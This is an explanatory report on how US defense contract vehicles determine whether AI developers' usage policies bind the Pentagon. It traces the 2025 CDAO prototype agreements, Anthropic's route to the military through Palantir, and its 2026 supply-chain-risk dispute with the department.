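# How defense contract vehicles shape what safety terms AI developers can enforce

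## How the Pentagon buys AI and where a developer's safety terms come from

The United States Defense Department gets its most capable AI models from private developers, among them Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok). Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War. Developers set rules for how customers may use their models, and some of those rules prohibit uses that would be lawful for a military. Whether such a rule binds the department depends on what the parties wrote into their contract and on the kind of contract they used.

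A contract vehicle is the legal form a purchase takes. An office that wants a language model can buy it under a standard federal contract, add it to a software licence it already holds, order it from a schedule of pre-negotiated offers, receive it inside another company's product, or sign an agreement outside the ordinary procurement rules. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argued in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products, and that how far they can do so depends on the acquisition pathway, the type of contract and the terms the parties negotiate.

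### The FAR and other transactions

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) sets the ordinary rules for federal contracts. It governs how agencies choose suppliers and supplies standard clauses on changes, termination and disputes. A company that signs a FAR contract therefore accepts much of the text as given, although how much weight its own commercial terms carry depends on which part of the FAR the buyer uses.

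An other transaction agreement (OT) is a defense agreement outside those rules. It is called "other" because Congress gave the department power to enter into transactions other than contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. The parties negotiate most of the terms, starting with a "blank sheet of paper", according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

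Congress first granted OT authority in 1989 to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, temporarily and only for research. It later made the authority permanent, extended it to the whole department and widened it to prototypes and production. The main purpose was to attract companies that do not usually sell to the military. Such companies had told GAO that they worried about losing intellectual property rights, waiting too long for the department to award a contract, and having to build an accounting system that only the government requires. An OT can avoid all of these problems. In GAO's assessment, OTs also carry a risk of less accountability and transparency, because they lack the oversight that comes with the FAR.

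OTs come in three types. A research OT pays for basic, applied or advanced research. A prototype OT, or prototype agreement, pays for building something and testing whether it suits military use. A production OT buys the result at scale, and it may go to the prototype's maker without a new competition if certain conditions hold. The department can also move from a prototype OT to a FAR contract. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2024, the department committed $62.9 billion through prototype and production OTs, and GAO attributed 90 percent of it to prototypes. The yearly total for both types rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024.

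### When the department may use a prototype agreement

Section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, authorizes prototype agreements. The project must be directly relevant to making the department's personnel more effective, or to improving systems that the armed forces use or plan to acquire. It must also meet a broad definition of a prototype project, which includes proofs of concept, agile software development, demonstrations of operational utility, and "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". Under that wording, a chatbot that millions of people already use can be a prototype if the military application is new.

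At least one of four further conditions must hold:

- a nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes part to a significant extent;
- all the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional defense contractors;
- sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the project's cost;
- the agency's senior procurement executive determines in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

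A company is "nontraditional" if, roughly, it has not done defense work under the government's full cost accounting standards in the past year. Large, established companies can qualify. GAO lists Microsoft as nontraditional, with $1.7 billion in OT money over four years. Most frontier AI developers should meet the first condition easily.

Larger agreements need approval from more senior officials. If the department expects a prototype project to cost more than $100 million, including options, the head of the contracting activity must determine in writing that the conditions are met and that an OT is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, the senior procurement executive or the director of certain agencies must make that determination, and the department must notify the congressional defense committees 30 days ahead. The U.S. Code also requires competition "to the maximum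 extent practicable" and, for most agreements worth over $5 million, a clause that lets the head of GAO examine the participants' records.

These conditions all concern who takes part, who pays and who signs off. Section 4022 has no rules on how the military may use the prototype, whether the developer may monitor that use, or when the developer may withdraw from the agreement. The parties have to negotiate those terms, and if the developer doesn't raise them, no standard clause applies by default.

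### The March 2025 software memo

On March 6, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (Department of Defense, 2025), a one-page memo that made other transactions (OTs) the normal way to buy much of the department's software. He complained that the department still bought software through a process designed for hardware, while commercial industry had changed its approach. *Pentagon software buying process shifts towards more access* (Stone, 2025), a Reuters report, described the aim as greater access to commercial and nontraditional software suppliers.

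The memo made the Software Acquisition Pathway, an internal procedure for delivering software quickly and in repeated releases, the preferred route for all software development in weapon and business programs. For purchases on that pathway, it made OTs and Commercial Solutions Openings the default contracting tools wherever the law permits them. A Commercial Solutions Opening is a general call for proposals in which the department describes a need and companies offer commercial technology to meet it. The department can use the opening to find a supplier and then sign an OT with that supplier. Hegseth also forbade the department's components to add restrictions beyond what statute requires. President Trump followed in April 2025 with an executive order that directed a preference for OTs in defense acquisition.

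Early figures show little effect from the directive. GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) counted 1,849 OT awards and modifications in the second quarter of fiscal year 2025 and 2,069 in the third, against 1,879 and 1,979 in the same quarters a year earlier. Army spending through OTs fell over the period while Air Force spending rose, and the Navy and Marine Corps spent nothing through Commercial Solutions Openings in the third quarter. The analysts called the directive apparently "stillborn", but that seems premature, because the data stop at the end of June 2025 and the directive covered only programs still in planning, whose awards would come later.

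### Who buys, who signs and how much money is committed

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is the most important Pentagon office for frontier AI. The department created it in 2022 by merging several AI efforts under the Secretary of Defense, and it is a central source of expertise and infrastructure for the armed services and defense agencies. In July 2025, CDAO announced that it had used its own buying authority to award other transaction (OT) agreements to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025).

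The Pentagon also buys AI outside CDAO. HigherGov, a vendor of procurement data, lists a separate prototype agreement between OpenAI and U.S. Cyber Command from October 2025, for training on an AI platform. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, negotiates terms that other agencies then order under. CDAO also supplied models to military commands through a workspace that the Army runs on Ask Sage software, and through existing data platforms such as the Maven Smart System. One developer can therefore have several sets of terms in force with the same department at once.

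In some of these arrangements, the developer has no contract with the government. The prime contractor signs with the government and may hire subcontractors to do part of the work. A subcontractor's contractual rights are against the prime contractor. An integrator is a company that holds the government contract and builds another firm's model into its own product. Palantir, a data-analysis company, is an integrator for Claude, which Anthropic described in 2025 as "integrated into mission workflows on classified networks" through their partnership. If an officer using such a product breaks one of Anthropic's rules, Anthropic may have to seek a remedy from its partner first, because the officer's employer has no contract with Anthropic for that product.

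The sums in press releases also need careful reading. A ceiling is the most that an agreement may pay, and an obligation is the money the government has committed so far. The Department of War's June 2025 notice of OpenAI's agreement listed a value of $200 million and an obligation at signing of $1,999,998, or about one percent. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) noted that many large defense technology contracts guarantee only a small share of their headline value and leave the rest to options that the department may never exercise. The Cyber Command agreement had a ceiling of only $3.5 million, but the government obligated all of it, which is more than CDAO initially committed to OpenAI. For a developer deciding whether it can afford to insist on a term, or to walk away over one, the obligation is a better guide than the ceiling.

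### Where safety terms come from

Most safety terms start in a usage policy, the developer's list of permitted and forbidden uses. When OpenAI announced its 2025 agreement, it said that all use cases "must be consistent with OpenAI's usage policies and guidelines", and a company official told Breaking Defense that those policies ruled out developing or using weapons. Such an announcement is evidence of what the developer intends, but the policy binds the Pentagon only if the contract includes it. Readers can check a public claim about safety terms by looking for the clause that includes the policy.

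Developers also adapt their policies to the customer. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes one such policy in detail. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for defense work was looser than its commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court treated it as undisputed that this policy was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

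Developers also set technical limits, which take effect without anyone invoking a contract clause. A developer trains some refusals into the model and may run a safety stack around it of filters, classifiers (smaller programs that flag or block suspect requests) and monitoring. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts, because the agency was using the general commercial model instead of the government version. The contract matters when the customer wants such a limit removed or the developer wants to keep it.

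Safety terms fall into four kinds, according to what they control.

Terms on use set out what the customer may and may not do with the model. For example, Anthropic bans using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. The department prefers an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use the model for any purpose the law allows.

Terms on data and visibility determine what the developer may learn about how the customer uses the model, and what either side may do with the data that passes through it. They might, for example, give the developer access to monitoring records. Anthropic lacked that access in its defense work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt but that Anthropic could not see the scores. A ban on surveillance is less useful to a developer that cannot tell whether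 surveillance is taking place.

Terms on model updates decide who may change the model or its safety stack, and when. OpenAI claimed "full discretion" over its safety stack under its February 2026 agreement with the department, including the ability to update the classifiers that monitor use. Tillipman noted in Washington Technology that the published text does not settle which provision takes precedence if a classifier blocks a lawful use.

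Termination terms determine who may end an agreement, on what grounds, and after how much warning. OpenAI has said that it could end its agreement if the government broke the terms. How useful that would be depends on the provisions for notice, time to cure a breach, and disputes. OpenAI had published none of these provisions when Tillipman wrote.

### Timeline, July 2025 to autumn 2026

- July 14, 2025: CDAO announces the agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling.
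- January 9, 2026: Hegseth orders the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.
- February 27, 2026: Anthropic having refused to drop two restrictions, Trump orders federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announces a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets the department exclude a supplier on national security grounds.
- March 4 and 9, 2026: The department formally notifies Anthropic, which then sues in two courts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.
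- March 26 and April 8, 2026: A federal judge in California rules for Anthropic at an early stage, and the federal appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the designation before it, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported.
- August 27, 2026: The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California grants Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims.
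- September 8, 2026: The Intercept, a news outlet, publishes the four developers' agreements after suing to obtain them, with a report by Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.
- September 25, 2026: The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upholds the exclusion under a separate statute; Anthropic seeks a rehearing on October 13.

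## Which contract governs the model

A usage policy that binds the Defense Department under one contract may not bind it under another, even for the same model. Tillipman (2026) argued in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that a developer's rights and remedies depend on who holds the government contract, which vehicle governs it, and how the model reaches the user. Anyone judging whether a developer could enforce an announced restriction needs to know these facts first.

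### Finding the governing contract

An analyst who opens Claude inside a Palantir application works under Palantir's contract with the government, even though Anthropic signed its own prototype agreement with CDAO in July 2025. Tillipman treated these as separate arrangements. A restriction that Anthropic negotiated with CDAO would not automatically cover Palantir's users.

The next step is to find out which company signed with the government, and under what authority. Clause numbers often identify the authority. A prototype agreement is made under section 4022 of title 10. A commercial purchase under FAR Part 12 contains the standard clause 52.212-4, and an order under a GSA schedule contains GSA's version of that clause, 552.212-4. Public announcements may omit these details. OpenAI called its February 2026 arrangement an agreement, a contract and a deal, and Tillipman noted that the company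 never identified the contract vehicle.

The next step is to find the usage policy, which may be in the contract itself, in an attachment, or in a document that the contract incorporates by reference. If the policy conflicts with another term, the contract's order-of-precedence clause determines which one prevails.

### Six routes compared

In Washington Technology, Tillipman compared five ways for an agency to buy AI. The table lists those five and adds a sixth, the subcontract through an integrator. The last column shows who could act if the government broke a restriction on use.

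| Route | Whose terms are the starting point | Who can change them | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase (FAR Part 12) | The developer's customary licence, alongside clause 52.212-4 | The department and the contractor, by agreement | The contractor, through a claim against the government |
| Add-on to an enterprise licence | The agreement the agency already has with its software vendor | The agency and the vendor, usually by reopening the whole agreement | The vendor that holds the agreement |
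| GSA schedule order | The master agreement that GSA negotiated | GSA and the schedule contractor; the ordering office has little power | The schedule contractor, through a claim, while it keeps supplying the product |
| Negotiated contract (FAR Part 15) | The agency's solicitation and the FAR's clauses | Both parties before signing; afterwards the government can direct some changes alone | The contractor, through a claim against the government |
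| OT | No standard terms | Both parties, by negotiation | Either party, by whatever procedure the agreement provides |
| Subcontract through an integrator | The developer's agreement with the integrator | The developer and the integrator, often under pressure from the government customer | The developer against the integrator; only the integrator against the government |

Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini reach many agencies as additions to software they already license. An agency that wants special terms for the AI has to renegotiate the entire deal, so the vendor's commercial terms usually stay in place. If the vendor built the feature on another company's model, that company is in much the same position as a subcontractor.

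FAR Part 15 gives an agency more room than any other FAR route to negotiate usage rights, data rights and oversight. According to Tillipman, agencies often avoid it for AI because it is slow. It can also be risky for a developer that builds something new with government money. The Defense Department's rules on noncommercial software, *Computer Software, Computer Software Documentation, and Associated Rights*, give the government an irrevocable licence whose breadth generally depends on who paid for development:

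- If the government paid for everything, it gets unlimited rights, and the contractor cannot restrict them without its agreement.
- If both sides paid, the government gets rights for government purposes, nominally for five years, and unlimited rights after that.
- If the contractor paid for everything, the government gets only "restricted rights" and must negotiate for more.

The department can apply these tests to separable pieces of software, so a privately trained model and a government-funded addition could carry different rights. Before accepting money to customise a model, a developer should have the contract state which rights apply to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces).

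Suppose a usage policy forbids mass surveillance of Americans. The contract route determines whether that ban binds the department. If the department buys the model under Part 12 and attaches the policy to the contract, the ban binds the department. Under a schedule order, the ban binds the department if GSA accepted it in the master agreement, and the ordering office generally cannot remove it. Under an OT, the ban binds the department only if the parties wrote it into the agreement. If an integrator accepted the policy but its own contract with the department contains no such ban, only the integrator is bound.

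### How a commercial licence enters a federal contract

In 2025 the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, began issuing shorter versions of its parts for agencies to adopt through deviations, which are formal departures from the codified rules. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* has required defense contracting officers to use the new Part 12 since February 1, 2026. The deviation stays in force until the department rescinds it or the permanent regulations incorporate it. Sacilotto, Howard and Sizemore report in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* that the council has since issued the first four of 12 planned proposed rules to make the overhaul permanent.

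The contracting officer needs a basis for treating the model as commercial to use Part 12. A chatbot sold to the public should qualify easily. A version made specially for the government is less certain to qualify, although the law firm WSGR says commercial products include those with minor modifications for federal needs. The Department of War also allows contracting officers to treat supplies and services from nontraditional defense contractors as commercial. If the department has already bought an item under Part 12, it must normally use Part 12 to buy it again, unless the head of the contracting activity determines otherwise. A developer's first sale under Part 12 can therefore strengthen its case for commercial treatment in later sales.

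When a purchase falls under Part 12, the developer's own licence is the starting point. Part 12, as rewritten in the *FAR Overhaul*, requires agencies to acquire commercial software under the licences that vendors customarily give the public, if those licences are consistent with federal law and meet the government's needs. Agencies generally cannot require a vendor to give the government further rights to use or modify its software unless both sides agree.

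The parties attach the licence to the contract as an addendum, and under the new Part 12 the government "should have only those rights specified in the license". The previous text used "shall", so the change to "should" weakened the rule somewhat. The change may matter little for direct defense purchases, because under the department's deviation software buyers follow its own rules on *Computer Software, Computer Software Documentation, and Associated Rights*, which still use "shall". If the department needs rights that the public licence does not give, it must negotiate for them and list them in the licence or an addendum. These rules do not apply to software that the department orders through a GSA schedule.

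If the licence is missing or vague, no standard clause supplies the terms. The defense rules prescribe no clause for commercial software, and the law firm PilieroMazza noted that the overhaul deleted the FAR's optional clause but kept the underlying policy.

A usage policy in the licence therefore limits the rights the government acquires. But because the licence must also meet the government's needs, a contracting officer who follows Hegseth's January 2026 order on "any lawful use" clauses can refuse to buy under a more restrictive licence. An officer who accepts the restrictive licence cannot later claim wider rights under it.

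Developers also have to make sure that someone attaches their licence to the contract. BSA, a software trade association, told the FAR Council in July 2026 that some contracting officers are reluctant to attach commercial terms, or do not realise that these terms take precedence over conflicting FAR clauses. It objected to two changes in the proposed version of clause 52.212-4. The first would delete specific mention of software licence agreements from the order of precedence. The second would rank other contract clauses above the addenda that contain commercial licences. BSA was worried about intellectual property, but the second change could also let an "any lawful use" clause elsewhere in the contract prevail over safety terms in the licence, such as a usage policy.

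### Licence terms that federal law overrides

Some ordinary licence terms have no effect when the customer is the federal government. The clearest example is open-ended indemnity, a promise to cover the vendor's losses however large. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided, which an unlimited promise could do. The problem came up when agencies signed up for social media services, and in 2013 the FAR Council issued an interim rule to address it.

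Clause 52.212-4 now has a paragraph on such "unauthorized obligations". The *FAR Overhaul* text lets the parties adapt much of the clause to commercial practice, but not this paragraph or several others that implement statutes, including the one on disputes. The paragraph on unauthorized obligations applies automatically even to small purchases on a government credit card.

GSA's *Contract Terms and Conditions* overrides far more. When a purchase under a GSA contract involves a commercial licence, the agency's clause rewrites the licence as follows:

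- **Suspension and termination.** The supplier may not revoke, suspend or terminate the government's rights on its own unless the contract allows it. If it believes that the agency has broken the licence, it must pursue a legal claim and keep performing.
- **Injunctions and arbitration.** A court can order the government to stop something only where a statute explicitly provides for that. Binding arbitration needs specific authorization in agency guidance.
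- **Governing law.** Federal law applies, and terms that choose a state's law or a particular court generally drop out.
- **Updates to the terms.** The supplier may revise the licence alone only if the change is not material. A revision that alters the government's rights or obligations, raises its prices or lowers the level of service needs a modification that both sides accept.
- **Audits.** The supplier can keep a right to audit the agency's compliance, but it must pay for the audit, and any disputed charge goes through the disputes process.
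- **Confidentiality.** The licence agreement itself does not count as confidential information.

GSA kept this clause in the June 2026 update of its acquisition manual. These overrides don't remove restrictions on use, and the clause makes the licence binding on the ordering agency. A ban on mass surveillance therefore still applies, but the developer can no longer cut off an agency that ignores it. The ban also has to be in the version of the policy that the government accepted. If the developer adds a prohibited use to its website after the award, the government must consent because the addition changes its rights. GSA has separately proposed an AI clause that would limit use restrictions directly.

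A direct defense purchase under Part 12 does not automatically include GSA's extra overrides. In an October 2021 rule, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found the order of precedence in the FAR's clause unclear and warned that it could let a supplier's terms supersede the contract's. A developer might therefore keep more of its licence remedies than under a schedule order. But the Contract Disputes Act still applies, and the EPA noted that contractors must keep performing while a dispute is pending. Other transactions (OTs) fall outside both the FAR and that Act, so a developer can negotiate for a right to suspend service that it would not have under a schedule order.

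### Claude's route through Palantir

Anthropic began supplying the Defense Department through Palantir in 2024 and began working with it directly in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In February 2026, Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) reported that Claude was the only major developer's model then available on the military's classified platforms. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) traced this access to Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform and Amazon's Top Secret Cloud.

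The August 2026 ruling in Anthropic's favor, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), helps to reconstruct the steps:

1. Anthropic trains a model and provides it to the department or to a prime contractor.
2. Cloud providers and the department test the model before the department approves it for operations.
3. Palantir builds the model into software for a particular task. Albergotti, who had spoken to people at the company, estimated that language models usually make up 10 to 20 percent of such an application.
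4. Military personnel use the application. Anthropic cannot see their prompts.

Anthropic's usage policy became part of this contract chain through the company's agreements with partners such as Palantir. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the policy as one to which the department's "platform partners agreed". Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its other lawsuit, described a usage policy with a government-specific addendum. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, also placed the terms in a partner agreement, referring in a March 2026 memo to Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor".

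Anthropic argued that the department had accepted these restrictions, because it knew of them, did not object and expanded its use of Claude. This is good evidence that the restrictions caused little trouble at first, but it does not establish that the department promised Anthropic anything. If Palantir's contract with the department did not repeat the restrictions, only Palantir had promised to observe them.

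*Computer Software, Computer Software Documentation, and Associated Rights*, part of the defense software rules, defines "contractor" to include subcontractors and suppliers at any tier, and gives the government only the rights in the licence under which it obtained commercial software. Anthropic could have argued that the department did not gain wider rights in Claude by obtaining the model through Palantir, but it would probably have had to make that argument through Palantir.

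Anthropic told the appeals court in its brief that it could influence the department's use of a model only before deployment. After that, it had to ask the department or a partner to find out about a particular use.

Anthropic's position was strongest before it agreed to a sale. According to Albergotti, it had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies because it would not make an exception for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. At that stage, a developer can refuse a use without having to detect or prove a violation.

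The government has leverage over the integrator too. According to Anthropic, the department's ordinary procurement tools include agreeing with a prime contractor to remove a subcontractor. Other agencies can do the same. In February 2026, after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, State Department staff exchanged instructions to "strip them out as a sub", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

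### The question about the Venezuela operation

In January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Two sources told Axios that the military had used Claude both to prepare for the operation and during it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did or whether the military had accessed it through Palantir. According to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had accessed Claude through Palantir. Albergotti wrote that Claude was on the screens of officials monitoring the operation but played no meaningful role in the capture.

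According to the department, Anthropic then asked about the raid in a way that implied disapproval. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether the military had used Claude (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). A department official told Fox News that the way the question came up alarmed the Palantir executive, who informed the Pentagon. In Albergotti's version, the exchange took place during a regular check-in between the companies, and the Palantir executive inferred that Anthropic disapproved. Officials took this as a warning that a supplier might resist the use of its technology in a military operation.

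Anthropic called this account false. A spokesperson told Axios that the company had not discussed the use of Claude in specific operations with the department. The spokesperson also denied that the company had discussed it with partners, including Palantir, "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". The company would not confirm whether anyone had used Claude in the raid. It said every use had to comply with its usage policies, and a source familiar with the discussions said the company was confident the military had complied.

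These accounts are closer than they seem. Anthropic did not deny that its staff talked to Palantir, and someone already worried that Anthropic would object could have heard a technical question about Claude's performance as an objection. In the Journal's more neutral version, as SAN summarized it, an Anthropic employee asked a Palantir counterpart how the model had been deployed.

The evidence that Anthropic tried to interfere is thin. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's record did not show whether the executive's concern was about Claude's abilities, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use. It was also undisputed that, before the government acted against Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company did not object.

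The question still had serious consequences, even though neither side alleged that the military had broken the usage policy. A department official told Fox News that the Pentagon might require all its contractors to certify that they did not use Anthropic's models. In his March memo, Michael cited Anthropic's questioning of an operation as one reason to treat the company as a supply chain risk. He also wrote that the contract with the prime contractor clearly permitted the use.

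A developer can prepare for this problem by negotiating an agreement with the integrator that specifies what the developer may ask about a deployment, who must answer, and when the integrator may pass the question on to its customer. Without such terms, even a routine inquiry depends on the goodwill of the integrator, which has its own relationship with the Pentagon to protect.

### How much the vehicle decides

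Tillipman's argument is strongest for commercial purchases and subcontracts. Under Part 12, the developer's customary licence applies by default, and the department must negotiate for broader rights. Tillipman points out that the relevant rights in a subcontract can be spread over several layers of agreements, so the developer's direct deal with the government may not fully determine how the military uses the model.

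OTs complicate the argument because, as Tillipman acknowledged in Washington Technology, an agency can use their flexibility to secure broad usage rights, and a contractor can use it to embed restrictions. How the military may use the model therefore depends much more on the agreement's text and the parties' bargaining power than on whether the agreement is an OT. Tillipman made a similar point about OpenAI's February 2026 deal, arguing that the published wording mattered less than the bargaining environment that produced it.

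The contract vehicle determines what happens when the parties leave something out, and who can go to court or bring a claim. If a Part 12 contract includes the developer's standard licence and the parties negotiate nothing else about use, the developer's restrictions apply, but if an OT has no terms on use, the developer has no restrictions to enforce. An OT can still be the better vehicle for a developer with enough leverage, because it can include remedies that the FAR's dispute rules would not allow.

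Hegseth's January 2026 order applies to all the contract routes, which reduces the difference between them. If contracting officers apply it consistently, a developer will face a demand for "any lawful use" whether it offers a commercial licence or negotiates an OT. It can bargain over that demand directly only if it is a party to the contract. A developer that sells through an integrator has to persuade the integrator to negotiate any restriction on use into the integrator's contract with the department.

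## What the 2025 prototype agreements say

A developer's protection under an other transaction (OT) depends on the agreed wording. Until September 2026, the public had seen very little of that wording for the four frontier AI agreements. In March, The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had published only snippets of its deal for classified networks. In July, Senator Warren objected in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Defense Department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails".

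### The lawsuit and the released papers

The Intercept requested the agreements under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which entitles the public to federal records unless an exemption applies. It then sued for them with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which has posted the released documents online. The lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. They include the original agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and some later modifications.

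Only one contract in the set, OpenAI's, concerns deployment on classified networks. When Biddle reported on the papers in September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the equivalent documents for the other developers. The government appears to have released nothing further by early December 2026. The papers also do not cover OpenAI's separate agreement with Cyber Command, or the agreements for classified systems that the department announced with eight companies on May 1, 2026. Warren's letter lists them as Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, Reflection, NVIDIA and SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI.

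OpenAI's agreement, number HQ0883-25-9-0012, began on June 16, 2025, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*. The other three followed in July. HigherGov lists the agreement ending in 0013 under Google, 0014 under Anthropic, and 0015 under AIQ Phase LLC, apparently the entity through which xAI contracted. All four had the same ceiling, and the government committed $1,999,998 to each at signing. OpenAI's record lists significant participation by a nontraditional defense contractor as the statutory condition its agreement met.

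By March 31, 2026, the parties had extended OpenAI's agreement by a year, to June 15, 2027, and expanded it to classified networks. This made the job much larger, but the public record shows only one dollar more in committed money. The department may have paid for the added work through another contract, possibly one it does not publish.

Records of these agreements can be misleading, and some are hard to access. HigherGov describes OpenAI's award as "worth up to $1,999,999", but that figure is the amount obligated, not the ceiling. Poulson noted in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the government's own database shows the Cyber Command agreement only to users who log in.

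### The parts of a prototype agreement

A prototype agreement usually consists of general articles and attachments that describe the work, the schedule and the payments. An agreements officer signs it for the government, and generally only an agreements officer can change it. If a program manager emails a developer to say that nobody will use its model to select targets, that email doesn't change the agreement.

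The articles contain the terms that apply to the whole agreement, such as its length, rights in data and software, confidentiality, disputes, termination, and the procedure for changes. A restriction on use is safest in the articles because it then covers every task, including any added later. Both parties must normally sign a change to an article. But they can agree in an OT to let the government alter some terms alone, so a developer should read the article on changes closely. It should also make sure that the articles take precedence over the attachments if the two conflict.

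The work statement sets out what the developer must do and deliver. In the four 2025 agreements, the general purpose is to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The work statement suits safety terms that are pieces of work, such as an evaluation the developer will run or a course it will teach. A restriction on use is weaker there because it may apply only to the task it accompanies. Suppose the first task is logistics planning, and the work statement prohibits using the model to support targeting. If the parties later add an intelligence task, the developer may have to negotiate the restriction again. Work statements also change often, and Biddle found that later versions of the 2025 agreements contained additional deliverables, although the government redacted the descriptions.

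The Pentagon's announcements describe all four agreements as "fixed amount", which usually means that the developer earns an agreed sum for completing each step, or milestone, whatever the step cost. A milestone can serve as a safety checkpoint if, for example, the model cannot go to a new command until the developer has finished an evaluation. But when a project runs late, both sides have a reason to shorten the evaluation, since the program office wants the tool and the developer wants the payment. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, said in its *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks* that testing and risk assessment typically take much longer than the four contracts seemed to allow. She also noted that the department had recently halved the size of its operational testing office.

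The success criteria used to judge a prototype might measure how accurately a model summarizes intelligence reports, or how much time it saves. If they measure only helpfulness, every refusal counts against the developer, including refusals its own policy requires. The developer can correct for this by adding a set of prohibited requests that the model must decline to pass. It needs to do this before testing begins, because afterward the department has little reason to accept a harder test. The criteria also affect eligibility for follow-on production, which legally depends in part on successful completion of the prototype.

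A follow-on clause covers the production award that may come after the prototype. That award is a separate agreement, so the prototype's safety terms do not carry over automatically. A developer can use the follow-on clause to require that the production award include them. The developer has the most reason to ask for this before signing the prototype agreement, when the department has not yet decided to rely on the product but still needs the developer's signature.

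Modifications are numbered documents that can change any of these parts. The "P" in a number such as P00003 means that the buying office issued the modification. Some modifications replace a single paragraph and others restate the entire agreement, so a reader has to check which text is current before relying on any clause. In March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that intelligence agencies could use the company's models only after "a follow-on modification" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That statement is reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI is willing to refuse such a modification, because the two parties could sign one at any time, possibly without announcing it.

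Because new terms require both signatures, a developer can block them. Anthropic's dispute with the department began during negotiations over modifications, when the company refused to sign a classified-network deal that lacked bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its refusal kept the department from adding the new terms to Anthropic's agreement but could not make the department continue buying.

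### What the developers agreed to do

Beyond access to a chatbot, all four agreements include an "information sharing" provision that covers expertise and data. The developers brief the department on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on its plans for adopting AI. In return, the department can give them test datasets, its plans for future adoption, and "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats". Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on responsible deployment.

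This exchange could help a developer enforce its safety terms, because the developer may learn before deployment what a command intends to do with a model. Anthropic said it could influence the department's use only at that stage. But the provision, as Biddle quotes it, lists what the department could share and gives the developer no right to any particular briefing. A general briefing on missions also wouldn't show what personnel later typed into the model, so a developer that wants those records has to negotiate for them separately.

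The contracts also call for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the developers predict what dangers their next models might create, so that the department can avoid "strategic surprise". Engineers and policy experts from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis and decide what they would do.

Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Biddle that companies should not report on the risks of their own products because they have a conflict of interest. She prefers independent assessment, and said the labs' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and had focused on risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. Her objection is a good reason not to treat the forecasts as a safety check. They may still be useful, because developers know things about unreleased models that outsiders do not,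 and a written warning makes it harder for the department to say later that it did not know of a danger. However, none of the language Biddle quotes requires the department to act on a forecast. A developer could give a warning consequences by tying it to a milestone, so that a serious finding delays the next deployment.

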